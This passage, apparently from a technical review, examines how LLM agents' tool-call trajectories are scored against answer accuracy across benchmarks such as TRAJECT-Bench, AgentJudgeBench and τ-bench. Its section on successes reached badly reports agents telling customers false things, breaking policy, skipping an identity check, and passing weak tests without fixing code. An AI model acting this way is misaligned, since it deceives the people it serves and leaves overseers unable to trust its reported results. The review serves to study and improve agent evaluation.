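These accuracies cover all steps, including the many with nothing wrong. If one step in five were unnecessary, a judge that flagged nothing would score 80%. The inserted steps may also be easier to spot than the mistakes real agents make.

The researchers then scored nine agents on GTA. The table shows six of them, with trajectory scores averaged over four judges:

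| Agent | Answer accuracy | Efficiency | Steps without hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 93.8% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 52.0% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 39.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 77.8% | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | – | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The clearest difference is between Qwen-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which were about equally accurate but 12 points apart on efficiency. The researchers also describe Qwen-72B as more efficient than GPT-4.1, but the gap is only one point, and GPT-4.1's score ranged from 89.6% to 96.6% depending on the judge. o3-mini's low adaptivity may be real, but its published adaptivity values are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests it encountered only about 22 failed tools.

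Mistral-7B almost never hallucinated because it tended to give up. It has no efficiency score because TRACE's main results measure efficiency only on runs that reached the right answer. The efficiency score therefore depends on the outcome. For example, the Lisbon agent's four calls would score 0.50 when the index held only the March email, but the same calls would get no score when the June email misled the agent.

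This also means that each agent's efficiency is measured on a different set of questions. A weak agent may have solved only the easy ones, which need fewer steps. It would be fairer to compare two agents on the questions that both answered correctly.

### How well judges agree with a program

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges do without a reference plan. They generated 3,808 office tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five calls, and wrote easy, medium and hard wordings of every request. Five models wrote plans. Six judge setups then scored each plan at 0, 0.5 or 1 for its tools, parameters, order and coverage of the request, once with the reference plan and once without it. GPT-5.4 served as both a planner and a judge.

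A program scored the same plans against the reference. For each of the four scores,

agreement = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

The program would give the Lisbon agent 0.67 for tools, 0.50 for parameters, 0.67 for order and 1 for coverage. A judge that gave the agent full marks on all four would average 71% agreement with the program, despite finding none of the agent's errors.

In general, the agreement of a judge that always gives full marks equals the average program score of the plans. Verma and colleagues publish those averages, so it is possible to compare their judges with this very lazy one. The figures below are averages over the five planning models:

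| Wording of the request | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference | Always full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.5% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 86.5% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Hard | 78.6% | 80.9% | 75.5% |

Without a reference plan, the judges beat a baseline that always gives full marks by only about two to three points. On hard requests planned by Llama-3.3-70B, they did slightly worse than the baseline, averaging 84.3% compared with 84.5%.

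The researchers emphasize that all the judges were within a few points of each other on hard requests, and attribute this mainly to the task's difficulty. A simpler explanation is that the judges gave nearly every plan high marks. In the prompt without a reference plan, the researchers told them to start from full marks. When the researchers lowered this to half marks, agreement on hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planners, but no more than 1 point for the others.

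Adding a reference did not help every judge. It raised QwQ-32B's average agreement on hard requests from 78.3% to 82.8%, but across the benchmark it lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a plan for checking a cloud budget used a value that no earlier call had produced. Gemini flagged this without the reference but gave the order of the calls full marks with it.

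The researchers also gave the judges a reference from the wrong task. Gemini's agreement stayed within 1.8 points of its level with the right reference. They take this as proof that Gemini anchors on whatever reference it is given. But a judge that compared the plan with the wrong list should have rejected almost everything, so having any reference may have changed how strictly Gemini graded.

The program is also an imperfect standard. One person reviewed its scores on 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of them, but only 82.5% of the parameter scores, mostly because the program penalizes valid extra parameters. Using this person's verdicts as the standard moved QwQ-32B from first place to fourth. Nobody else labeled the same tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the change reflects one person's taste.

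Having QwQ-32B reason before grading changed agreement by at most 0.3 points. Asking for a separate score on each aspect instead of free-form feedback raised one judge's agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points but slightly lowered another's on hard requests.

### Yes-or-no rubrics for changing plans

A judge may be more consistent if it answers specific yes-or-no questions. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for 214 everyday tasks in which an agent must respect a user's preferences, such as a liking for iced coffee. The agent writes a plan before using any tools and must update it after every call.

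The first plan passes on quality only if it meets six criteria:

- It covers the goal.
- The agent can act on each step.
- The steps are in a workable order.
- It gets the information it needs with suitable tools.
- It is feasible under the task's constraints.
- It makes sense as a whole.

The rubric applies similar criteria to each update and also covers whether the agent changed the right steps. At the execution stage, it covers only whether the parameters reflect the user's preferences. Lai and colleagues leave out the quality of the tools' responses because a correct call can return a poor result.

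| Stage | Respects preferences | Sound plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 51.5% | 48.1% | 31.9% |
| Updates | 18.8% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Execution | 77.5% | Not scored | – |

These are averages over 15 models. The researchers conclude that updating the plan is the main bottleneck, but the stages are not equally strict. A task passes the update stage only if every update meets every criterion, so even a low error rate per update would cause many tasks to fail, as with long plans. The share of individual updates that pass would be a fairer comparison with first plans.

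### Judges that can use tools

A judge that only reads the trajectory has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can also search the web or inspect the files the agent left behind before deciding whether the run succeeded. Its 516 trajectories cover web search, files and databases, and office software.

Giving the judges tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 75.1%. Tools added the most for presentations, at 25 to 31 points, and less for search, at 5 to 19. The file and database trajectories are roughly balanced between successes and failures, so a judge that called every run a success would have an F1 of about 67% on them. GPT-5-mini with tools did hardly better than that, with 67.5% on files and 67.3% on databases.

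AJ-Bench's labels record whether the agent succeeded, not whether it planned well. A judge with access to the Lisbon mail server might find the June email and see that the answer was wrong, which would make it harder to grade the plan fairly. It would be safer to have one judge with tools grade the outcome and another without tools grade the plan.

Giving a judge tools doesn't make it immune to suggestion either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It still marked the run as failed because of a false report of a problem, attributed to an expert.

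### Checking a judge before using its scores

An evaluator can check a judge on a labeled sample before relying on it:

1. **Decide what the judge should see.** A judge of plans needs the question, the tool definitions and the plan. Leave out the final answer, and leave out tool results unless the judge is grading a response to them.
2. **Collect real trajectories and damaged copies.** The real ones should come from several agents and include both easy and hard tasks. *BabelJudge* (2026) makes damaged copies by, for example, swapping in a wrong tool, cutting a trajectory off halfway or padding it with extra steps. For the Lisbon plan, one copy could leave out the start date and another could search for the wrong manager.
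3. **Have two people label each plan independently.** They shouldn't see the final answer or the judge's score. If they often disagree with each other, the criteria need work before anyone blames the judge.
4. **Split the sample.** Use one half to improve the judge's prompt, as Jia and colleagues did, and the other only for the final test.
5. **Report missed faults and false alarms separately.** Compare each damaged copy with its original, as Mohammadi recommends, and compare the judge with one that always gives full marks.
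6. **Swap the answers.** Even if the judge won't normally see the answer, attach a right and a wrong one to the same plan and check whether its score changes. *AgentVidBench* has another useful test, a fake trajectory that confidently states the right answer without making any tool calls.
7. **Run the judge several times.** If its scores vary a lot on the same plan, use an average or a more specific rubric.

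The results can also be used to correct the judge's scores. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

true share of flawed plans = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of flawed plans, wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and flags 38% of a new agent's plans. The estimated share of flawed plans is (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new agent's plans as on the labeled sample. If the new agent's flaws are subtler, the judge will catch fewer of them and the 40% estimate will be too low. Labeling a few dozen new plans is therefore worthwhile whenever the agent, the tools or the judge changes, especially if developers also use the scores as training rewards.

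## How far trajectory scores and answer accuracy agree

Models that plan their tool calls well usually answer more questions correctly. But an agent can still answer correctly after planning badly, or incorrectly after planning well, and average scores don't show how often either happens.

### What each combination can mean

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good trajectory | The plan worked, or the model knew the answer anyway | The tools failed, the agent misread the results, the answer key is wrong, or the trajectory score missed a fault |
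| Bad trajectory | The fault was harmless, the agent was lucky or already knew the answer, or the reference leaves out a valid plan | The plan failed, or something else did |

The Lisbon agent's four calls can fall in any of these cells. If the evaluator compares only tool names and allows extra calls, the trajectory is good. If it also compares parameters, the missing end date makes the trajectory bad. The answer is right when the mail index holds only the March approval and wrong when the June email ranks first.

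A faulty reference plan puts sound runs in the bottom row. An agent that looks for the approval with one clever mail search will seem lucky if it answers correctly, or incompetent if a broken index leads it to a wrong answer. Even when a plan is bad, it may not be the reason the answer is wrong. After the failed import, the reference plan wouldn't have found the figure either.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) similarly points out that, with a single tool, a model may call it needlessly and still answer correctly, or leave it unused and fail.

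### TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* reports trajectory scores and answer accuracy for the same models. It has 1,228 tools and 5,670 queries in ten fields, including travel, finance and music. The researchers took the tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for software services. They ran each tool, dropped those that failed or returned nothing useful, and rewrote vague descriptions to match what the tools did. They also removed duplicate tools so that fewer plans would be valid.

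In parallel tasks, the calls don't depend on each other. A language model wrote a plan with a set number of calls, from three to more than ten, and then wrote two requests for the same plan. The direct request states what the user needs, such as hotels sorted by review score, while the indirect one only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a good record.

In sequential tasks, each call needs the output of an earlier one. The researchers built a graph showing which tools can use the output of which others, and wrote chains of tools by hand. A language model filled in the details and wrote the requests. People reviewed both kinds of task.

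Besides the parameter score discussed earlier, the benchmark has four main measures:

- **Exact match:** the share of tasks on which the agent called exactly the reference tools. It compares names only, so wrong parameters don't matter.
- **Inclusion:** the share of the reference tools that the agent called.
- **Trajectory satisfaction:** an LLM judge's rating of how well the calls would serve the request.
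- **Accuracy:** the share of final answers that an LLM judge accepts as matching the reference answer.

The table shows exact match followed by accuracy for ten models from 2025. Each model could choose only from tools in the query's field.

| Model | Parallel, direct | Parallel, indirect | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% / 91.1% | 44.2% / 49.8% | 80.7% / 84.8% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% / 90.5% | 44.5% / 51.7% | 81.9% / 81.3% |
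| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% / 89.8% | 44.0% / 47.9% | 82.4% / 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% / 88.9% | 43.9% / 45.8% | 82.5% / 82.3% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% / 86.3% | 37.6% / 47.2% | 78.9% / 76.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% / 83.4% | 15.5% / 38.0% | 69.3% / 67.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% / 90.2% | 32.1% / 44.8% | 82.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% / 78.2% | 21.6% / 26.3% | 61.3% / 65.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% / 71.4% | 13.5% / 24.6% | 58.3% / 57.3% |
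| gpt-oss-120B | 65.2% / 72.6% | 17.4% / 38.7% | 53.8% / 65.3% |

Trajectory exact match and answer accuracy tend to rise and fall together. When requests are worded indirectly instead of directly, Claude 4 drops from 84.6% to 44.5% on exact match and from 90.5% to 51.7% on accuracy. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97 for direct requests, 0.85 for indirect ones and 0.93 for sequential tasks. With only ten models, these correlations are rough, and the 95% interval for the 0.85 figure runs from about 0.48 to 0.96.

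The LLM judge doesn't add much to this. Its average rating is roughly ten or eleven times the exact-match rate for every model, even on indirect requests, where the average trajectory included more than half of the reference tools. The judge seems to have given very little credit for partly correct plans. The researchers call it an effective proxy for exact match, so it has the same limitations. It rated GPT-5 mini's plans for indirect requests at only 1.70, although the model answered 38.0% of those requests correctly.

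### Where the scores part

GPT-5 mini's accuracy on indirect requests is 22.5 points higher than its exact-match score, so it must have answered at least 22.5% of them correctly without calling exactly the right tools. For gpt-oss-120B, the figure is at least 21.3%.

Extra calls probably explain some of this. When asked about the airport in Zurich, for example, one model also called a tool that lists every airport code in the world. The extra call makes the model fail exact match, but its answer can still be right. Models may also have answered from memory, or the judge may have accepted incomplete answers. In the retriever test described earlier, Claude 4 rarely called exactly the right tools, but its accuracy was 26.4%.

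The difference between two averages gives only a minimum, though. Claude 4's scores on indirect requests fit both of these tables:

| Trajectory and answer | Scores agree closely | Scores are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, right answer | 44.5% | 23.0% |
| Exact match, wrong answer | 0% | 21.5% |
| No exact match, right answer | 7.2% | 28.7% |
| No exact match, wrong answer | 48.3% | 26.8% |

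In both cases exact match is 44.5% and accuracy is 51.7%. In the middle column every exact match leads to a right answer, while in the last column calling the right tools makes no difference to whether the answer is right. Only the scores for individual runs can show which case is closer to the truth.

The researchers also tested two models with ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, makes a call and reads the result before deciding what to do next:

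| Model and tasks | Exact match, without and with ReAct | Accuracy, without and with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, direct | 67.6% → 73.5% | 71.4% → 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7, indirect | 13.5% → 18.6% | 24.6% → 30.7% |
| Claude 3.7, sequential | 58.3% → 61.5% | 57.3% → 63.4% |
| Claude 4, direct | 84.6% → 89.2% | 90.5% → 92.8% |
| Claude 4, indirect | 44.5% → 46.3% | 51.7% → 41.8% |
| Claude 4, sequential | 81.9% → 82.7% | 81.3% → 84.2% |

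ReAct raised exact match in all six rows, and the researchers conclude that it consistently improves tool use. But Claude 4's answer accuracy on indirect requests fell by 9.9 points. With ReAct, Claude 4 must have called exactly the right tools and still answered wrongly on at least 4.5% of these requests. Its inclusion score (66.8% to 67.0%) and parameter score (79.4% to 79.7%) barely changed, so they don't explain the drop. It may have misread results in the longer conversations, or stopped before it had a complete answer.

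A net loss of 9.9 points could also result from a larger loss of correct answers, partly offset by newly correct ones. *When Tools Get in the Way* follows each question across several conditions for this reason.

### Newer models

The models in *TRAJECT-Bench* are now old. A June 2026 post from the same project, *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others*, covers newer ones but uses a private set of 250 coding, data and finance tasks. It reports accuracy and the number of turns, but not whether the tool calls were correct. The number of turns is a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5.5 got 45.9% of answers right in an average of 5.1 turns and Claude Opus 4.6 got 45.7% right in an average of 19.4.

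On the benchmark's indirectly worded tasks in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, GPT-5.5 made slightly more correct calls with lessons from past failures than with lessons from past successes, but gave slightly fewer right answers. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Claude 4's because it had to search for its tools first.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 score both calls and answers. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 349 mapping tasks based on questions from a forum for professionals. Every model had the same 128 tools and had to produce a data file that matched a reference file. The share of required operations a model performed correlated almost perfectly with the share of tasks it solved (r = 0.99), even though the models performed 68% to 83% of the required operations and solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks.

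Pothuri and colleagues examined 1,381 failed runs. A required operation was missing in 28.3% and the order was wrong in 18.4%. In 14.1%, the agent performed every required operation in a valid order and still produced a wrong file. The sequence of tool names shows no cause for these failures, but it leaves out parameters, which may have been wrong in some of the runs.

*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested models on 403 environmental science tasks. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 26B had nearly the same overall score for tool use, 41.1 and 41.8, but GPT-5.4 scored 12.3 for its numerical answers and Gemma scored 4.5. The benchmark gives no credit for an answer that its grading program can't parse, however good the tool calls were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 85.1% of failed tasks had a wrong or missing answer format, so some of the gap between tool-use scores and answer scores comes from formatting.

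### Successes reached badly

Other researchers start from successful runs and look for faults in how the agents got there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call the faulty runs "corrupt successes", and in *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call them "lucky passes". In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) look for broken rules. The share of successful runs found faulty ranges from almost none to most, largely because the researchers count different things.

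| Study | Tasks | Share of successes with a fault | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Airline and retail customer service | 27% to 78%, by model and domain | Breaking policy, telling the customer something false, or not doing or answering what the customer asked |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Software repair | 0.5% to 23.2%, by model | A low score for how the agent worked, partly based on other successful runs |
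| Sharma and colleagues | Airline, retail and telecom customer service | 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Breaking any rule found in the agent's instructions, or skipping an expected step |

**Corrupt successes.** Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, accepts a success only if it passes six checks. The agent must follow policy, respect the customer's wishes and answer every question. It must also describe the policy, the data and its own actions truthfully.

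| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: passed all checks | Airline: all successes | Airline: passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral is ahead of Kimi in retail before the checks are applied and behind afterward. However, most of the faults are outside the plan. In the airline runs, actions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, and many of the others were false statements. A search agent that made all the right calls and then misquoted an email would also fail.

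GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that it had labeled corrupt successes and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the labels. Few of the labels were therefore false alarms, but the researchers didn't check the runs that the judge had passed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. They also found some accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation while confirming an action, so the agent never carried it out.

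**Lucky passes.** Sahoo and colleagues studied 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A run succeeds if the repaired code passes the project's tests. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a graph of known solutions, leaving out the run being scored. A run scores high if it covers the steps of a known solution and moves sensibly from exploring the code to changing it and testing the change. Repeated failed attempts lower the score.

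The published shares give a complete two-by-two table:

| | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Process score above the cutoff | 1,014 | 373 |
| Process score below the cutoff | 122 | 306 |

About 73% of the runs above the cutoff passed, compared with 29% of those below it. The 122 runs at the bottom left are the lucky passes, which make up 10.7% of all successes. These numbers depend on the cutoffs. A passing run gets ten bonus points and needs 47 to avoid the lucky-pass label, while a failing run gets no bonus and needs 40 to stay in the top row. The researchers also chose the cutoff for passing runs because it separated passing runs from failing ones in an earlier sample, so some agreement between the rows and columns is built in.

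Fifteen of the lucky passes used a valid approach that was missing from the reference graph. Leaving them out lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%. Another 41 were partial repairs that passed because the tests weren't thorough, which is a fault in the answer check. In one run on a task from the Requests library, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code, yet the run counts as a pass. Either the tests missed the bug or the record is incomplete.

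The clearest cases are the 42 runs where the agent reached a working repair through repeated, disorganized attempts. The closest equivalent for a search agent is rewording a query until it returns something useful, which is often a reasonable way to search.

Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks whether the agent followed them. It also predicts which tool calls the task needs. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench, 48 contained at least one violation.

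In one of them, a customer asks the agent to cancel flights that clash. The agent cancels the right two but doesn't check afterward that the cancellations went through, which is a planning fault. It also writes to the customer in the same message as a tool call and comments that the new itinerary makes more sense, neither of which is a planning fault.

Writing a message and making a call at the same time accounted for 449 of Claude's 723 violations, so the 83% mostly reflects a formatting rule. Skipping a required identity check is much more serious, and only o4-mini did that, seven times. I would count such violations separately from matters of style.

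Following the rules on output is only loosely associated with success. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the lower score for these rules about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Across models and across tasks

A correlation across models compares their average trajectory scores with their average accuracy, and helps a developer predict which model will answer more questions correctly. A correlation across tasks uses the separate scores for each task, and can help predict which of an agent's answers are likely to be right.

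Trajectory scores and answer accuracy can differ a lot. In *TerraBench*, the average scores for tool choice and numerical answers have a correlation of about 0.86 across 17 models. The published correlations with numerical answers, which appear to use scores for individual tasks, are only 0.359 for tool choice, 0.357 for the order of calls, and 0.193 for parameters.

Averaging over many tasks removes most of the luck in individual runs. The averaged scores then mainly reflect the model's general ability, which improves both its planning and its reading. Trajectory scores and answer accuracy would therefore correlate strongly across models even if better planning contributed little to the answers.

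Parameters may still matter despite their low figure. Wrong parameter values appeared in 69.5% to 96.8% of failed tasks, depending on the model. If nearly every run gets some parameter wrong, the parameter score can't separate good runs from bad ones very well.

Comparing tasks within a single model controls for the model's ability but not for the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent plans well on 90% of the easy tasks and answers 90% of them correctly. On the hard tasks, both figures are 30%. Suppose also that, within each group, the quality of the plan is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

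| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 45% | 15% |
| Bad plan | 15% | 25% |

Over all the questions, the agent is right after 75% of good plans and 37.5% of bad ones, and the correlation between plan quality and answer accuracy is 0.375. This is slightly higher than the correlation *TerraBench* reports for tool choice, even though a better plan never helps here.

Difficulty can also produce a correlation across models if they face different tasks. Indirect wording is a form of difficulty too, and Claude 4's two scores fell together on *TRAJECT-Bench* because the requests became harder to understand. The reference plans stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than one between unrelated tasks, but the harder wording could have lowered each score separately.

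Difficulty can also hide a real benefit of extra searching. Agents need more searches on hard questions and answer them wrong more often, so searching more may look harmful across tasks even if it helps on every one.

In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of video-editing agents, tasks varied 2.6 times as much in difficulty as the agents did in ability. When the researchers compared agents on the same task, those that checked their work and rendered the video again did slightly better with human voters (2.1 points for each standard deviation). Within a single agent, the difference shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between agents may arise because checking helps a little or because better agents check more.

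Sahoo and colleagues tested whether task difficulty explained their results. Across the 47 tasks, a task's failure rate did not correlate with the average process score of its successful runs (r = 0.00). The ranking of the eight models by process score also stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight solved. So differences in difficulty probably don't explain why some models have more lucky passes. The test leaves out failed runs, so it can't show whether difficulty explains the link between process scores and passing.

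If an LLM judge sees the final answer, its trajectory score may partly be a score for that answer, which can explain some of the correlation with accuracy. Trajectory scores and accuracy can also differ. *Beyond the Final Answer* found models with the same accuracy but very different efficiency, and PlanBench-XL found models with similar shares of on-path calls but very different success rates.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

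The easiest improvement is to publish all four counts in the two-by-two table for each agent, along with the scores for each run. Benchmarks that report both scores already have this information.

Separating the effect of planning from agent ability and task difficulty takes repeated runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) explains that task difficulty affects comparisons of one agent's successes and failures across tasks, while ability affects comparisons of different agents on one task. Running the same agent on the same task several times keeps both fixed.

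Suppose an agent answers the Lisbon question ten times and gets it right six times. Pairing each right run with each wrong run gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. If the right run has the better trajectory score in 18 of them, the score ranks 75% of pairs correctly. A score unrelated to answer accuracy would rank about 50% correctly.

Only tasks with both successful and failed runs are useful for this comparison. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found both outcomes in 22% to 41% of the groups of repeated runs it examined. At those rates, an evaluator who needs 100 such tasks would need to run roughly 250 to 450.

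With several agents and many tasks, a statistical model can use all the runs:

log-odds of a right answer = agent's ability − task's difficulty + β × trajectory score

β measures how much a better trajectory score goes with right answers after allowing for the agent and the task. If agents have different strengths, it is better to give each combination of agent and task its own baseline, which brings the comparison back to repeated runs.

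*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs by how closely each keeps to the tools that successful runs have in common. Runs that keep to these tools more closely succeed more often, especially on short tasks and tasks with few tools, possibly because the agent has less time to recover from a mistake. An evaluator using this approach should exclude the run being scored when identifying the shared tools, because otherwise successful runs will match them partly by definition. The study also found that agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, so retrying isn't a useful sign of a bad run.

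Even when the agent and task are fixed, bad luck can cause both a poor trajectory and a wrong answer, without one causing the other. If the mail server fails in one run, for example, the agent may make several untidy retries and then answer wrongly. Giving every run the same recorded tool results would reduce this problem.

Reading a sample of the runs where the two scores disagree also helps. When a right answer follows a bad trajectory, the evaluator can check whether the reference left out a valid plan and whether the model can answer without tools. Replaying the same calls on changed data can show whether a fault was harmless. For example, adding the June email shows whether the Lisbon agent's missing end date mattered. When a wrong answer follows a good trajectory, the evaluator can check the parameters, then whether the right document appeared in the results, and finally whether the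 agent used it.

None of these comparisons can fully show that better plans cause more right answers, because runs with better plans may also differ in other ways. To test that, researchers have to change the plan while keeping the model, task and tools the same.

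## What happens when agents are improved against trajectory scores

Improving an agent's plans and rerunning the same tasks tests a trajectory score more strongly than correlating the score with answer accuracy. If the score measures planning, raising it should also raise accuracy. If the score rises and accuracy doesn't, the score may be measuring something other than planning, or the agent may not be following its improved plans.

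The simplest experiment changes only the first step of a run. In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions that a search agent answered correctly in some runs but not in others. They gave the agent either a correct or an incorrect first step and had it finish the run eight times. Success was 24 to 31 points lower after an incorrect first step, depending on the benchmark. Early decisions clearly matter, although a good first step may contain a lucky guess as well as a good plan. The experiment also changes the plan directly, so it doesn't show whether raising a plan score would help.

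### Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, built a plan score and then tested whether improving it helps. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 domains, in five settings:

- **Whole plans (1,109 cases).** The model writes every tool call before acting.
- **Next steps (900).** The model sees the run so far, with results, and writes the next one to three calls.
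- **Added tools (1,500).** The tool list also contains 2 to 10 related but useless tools.
- **Broken tools (300).** A tool the task needs returns an error, and a replacement with a different name is available.
- **Unsolvable tasks (400).** The model should refuse. One task asks it to add a phrase that the user mentioned in a phone call, which the model has no way of knowing.

Gemini 3 Pro judges each plan using a reference plan, but its instructions allow other valid routes. It scores plan correctness as pass or fail and plan grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that a nearly correct plan gets a higher grade than a very poor one. It also marks six types of error, such as breaking a constraint or misusing a tool.

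The first, third and fourth score columns show plan correctness. The broken-tool column counts switches to the replacement or another suitable tool, and the last column averages refusal rates over four kinds of unsolvable task.

| Model | Whole plans | Plan grade, whole plans | Next steps | Added tools | Broken tools | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 0.91 | 77.4% | 67.0% | 93.6% | 71.0% |
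| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 0.89 | 80.1% | 76.4% | 96.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 0.86 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 91.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 0.81 | 69.2% | 66.8% | 87.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 0.69 | 66.6% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.5% | 0.64 | 59.9% | 51.9% | 90.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 0.64 | 60.2% | 52.6% | 94.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 0.62 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 88.6% | 52.8% |
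| InternVL3.5-241B | 18.1% | 0.62 | 59.2% | 48.7% | 93.7% | 47.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16.2% | 0.61 | 49.7% | 45.3% | 86.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7% | 0.55 | 49.6% | 40.2% | 89.0% | 29.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 0.49 | 38.8% | 33.4% | 76.0% | 43.0% |

The models' scores differ much more on whole plans than on next steps. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 55 points on whole plans and by 20 on next steps. The gap is probably larger on whole plans because they are long, with reference solutions averaging about 12 steps.

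The added tools lowered GPT-5's correctness on whole plans from 77.3% to 55.4%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, which fails any plan that calls an added tool, even if the call does no harm. GPT-5 used these tools 115 times in 750 plans, so the rule can account for at most 15 of the 22 percentage points.

When a tool was broken, GPT-4o chose the designated replacement 42.3% of the time and used a different tool in another 46.3% of cases. Under the judge's instructions, using a different tool is correct, but Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4o as poor at handling broken tools because of the 42.3% figure alone.

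### Running the revised plans

Sun and colleagues tested whether better plan scores lead to better results, using 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench. A model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticized it using the benchmark's grade and error types, and the model revised it once. They then ran both versions of the plan with the same tools and settings.

| Test and model | Correct plans, before and after | Result without a plan | Result with first plan | Result with revised plan |
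|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

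Results improved in all six rows, but by much less than plan scores did. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40.5 points, while the average task reward rose by 0.03 to 0.07. A gain of 0.03 equals about six more solved tasks out of 200.

The τ²-bench results are better evidence than the ToolSandbox result, because the latter only measures how similar the run is to an expected trajectory. The critic also saw hidden information about the correct solution. Its instructions forbade it to reveal any steps, but saying what is wrong with a plan still gives useful hints. The experiment therefore supports the claim that better plans lead to better results, but it doesn't show that a critic without this information could produce the same gains.

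### Turning a score into a reward

Developers can also use a trajectory score to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

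If four attempts at the Lisbon question all end in a wrong answer, an answer-only reward gives each of them 0, and the agent learns nothing from them. A trajectory score can still favor an attempt that found the right manager and searched the mail.

The rewards vary in strictness. *MATCH* (2026) describes one method that gives credit only when everything is correct, one that adds up partial credit, and one that changes its strictness during training. Other methods add a penalty for extra calls or tool misuse.

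### ToolRL's reward for matching calls

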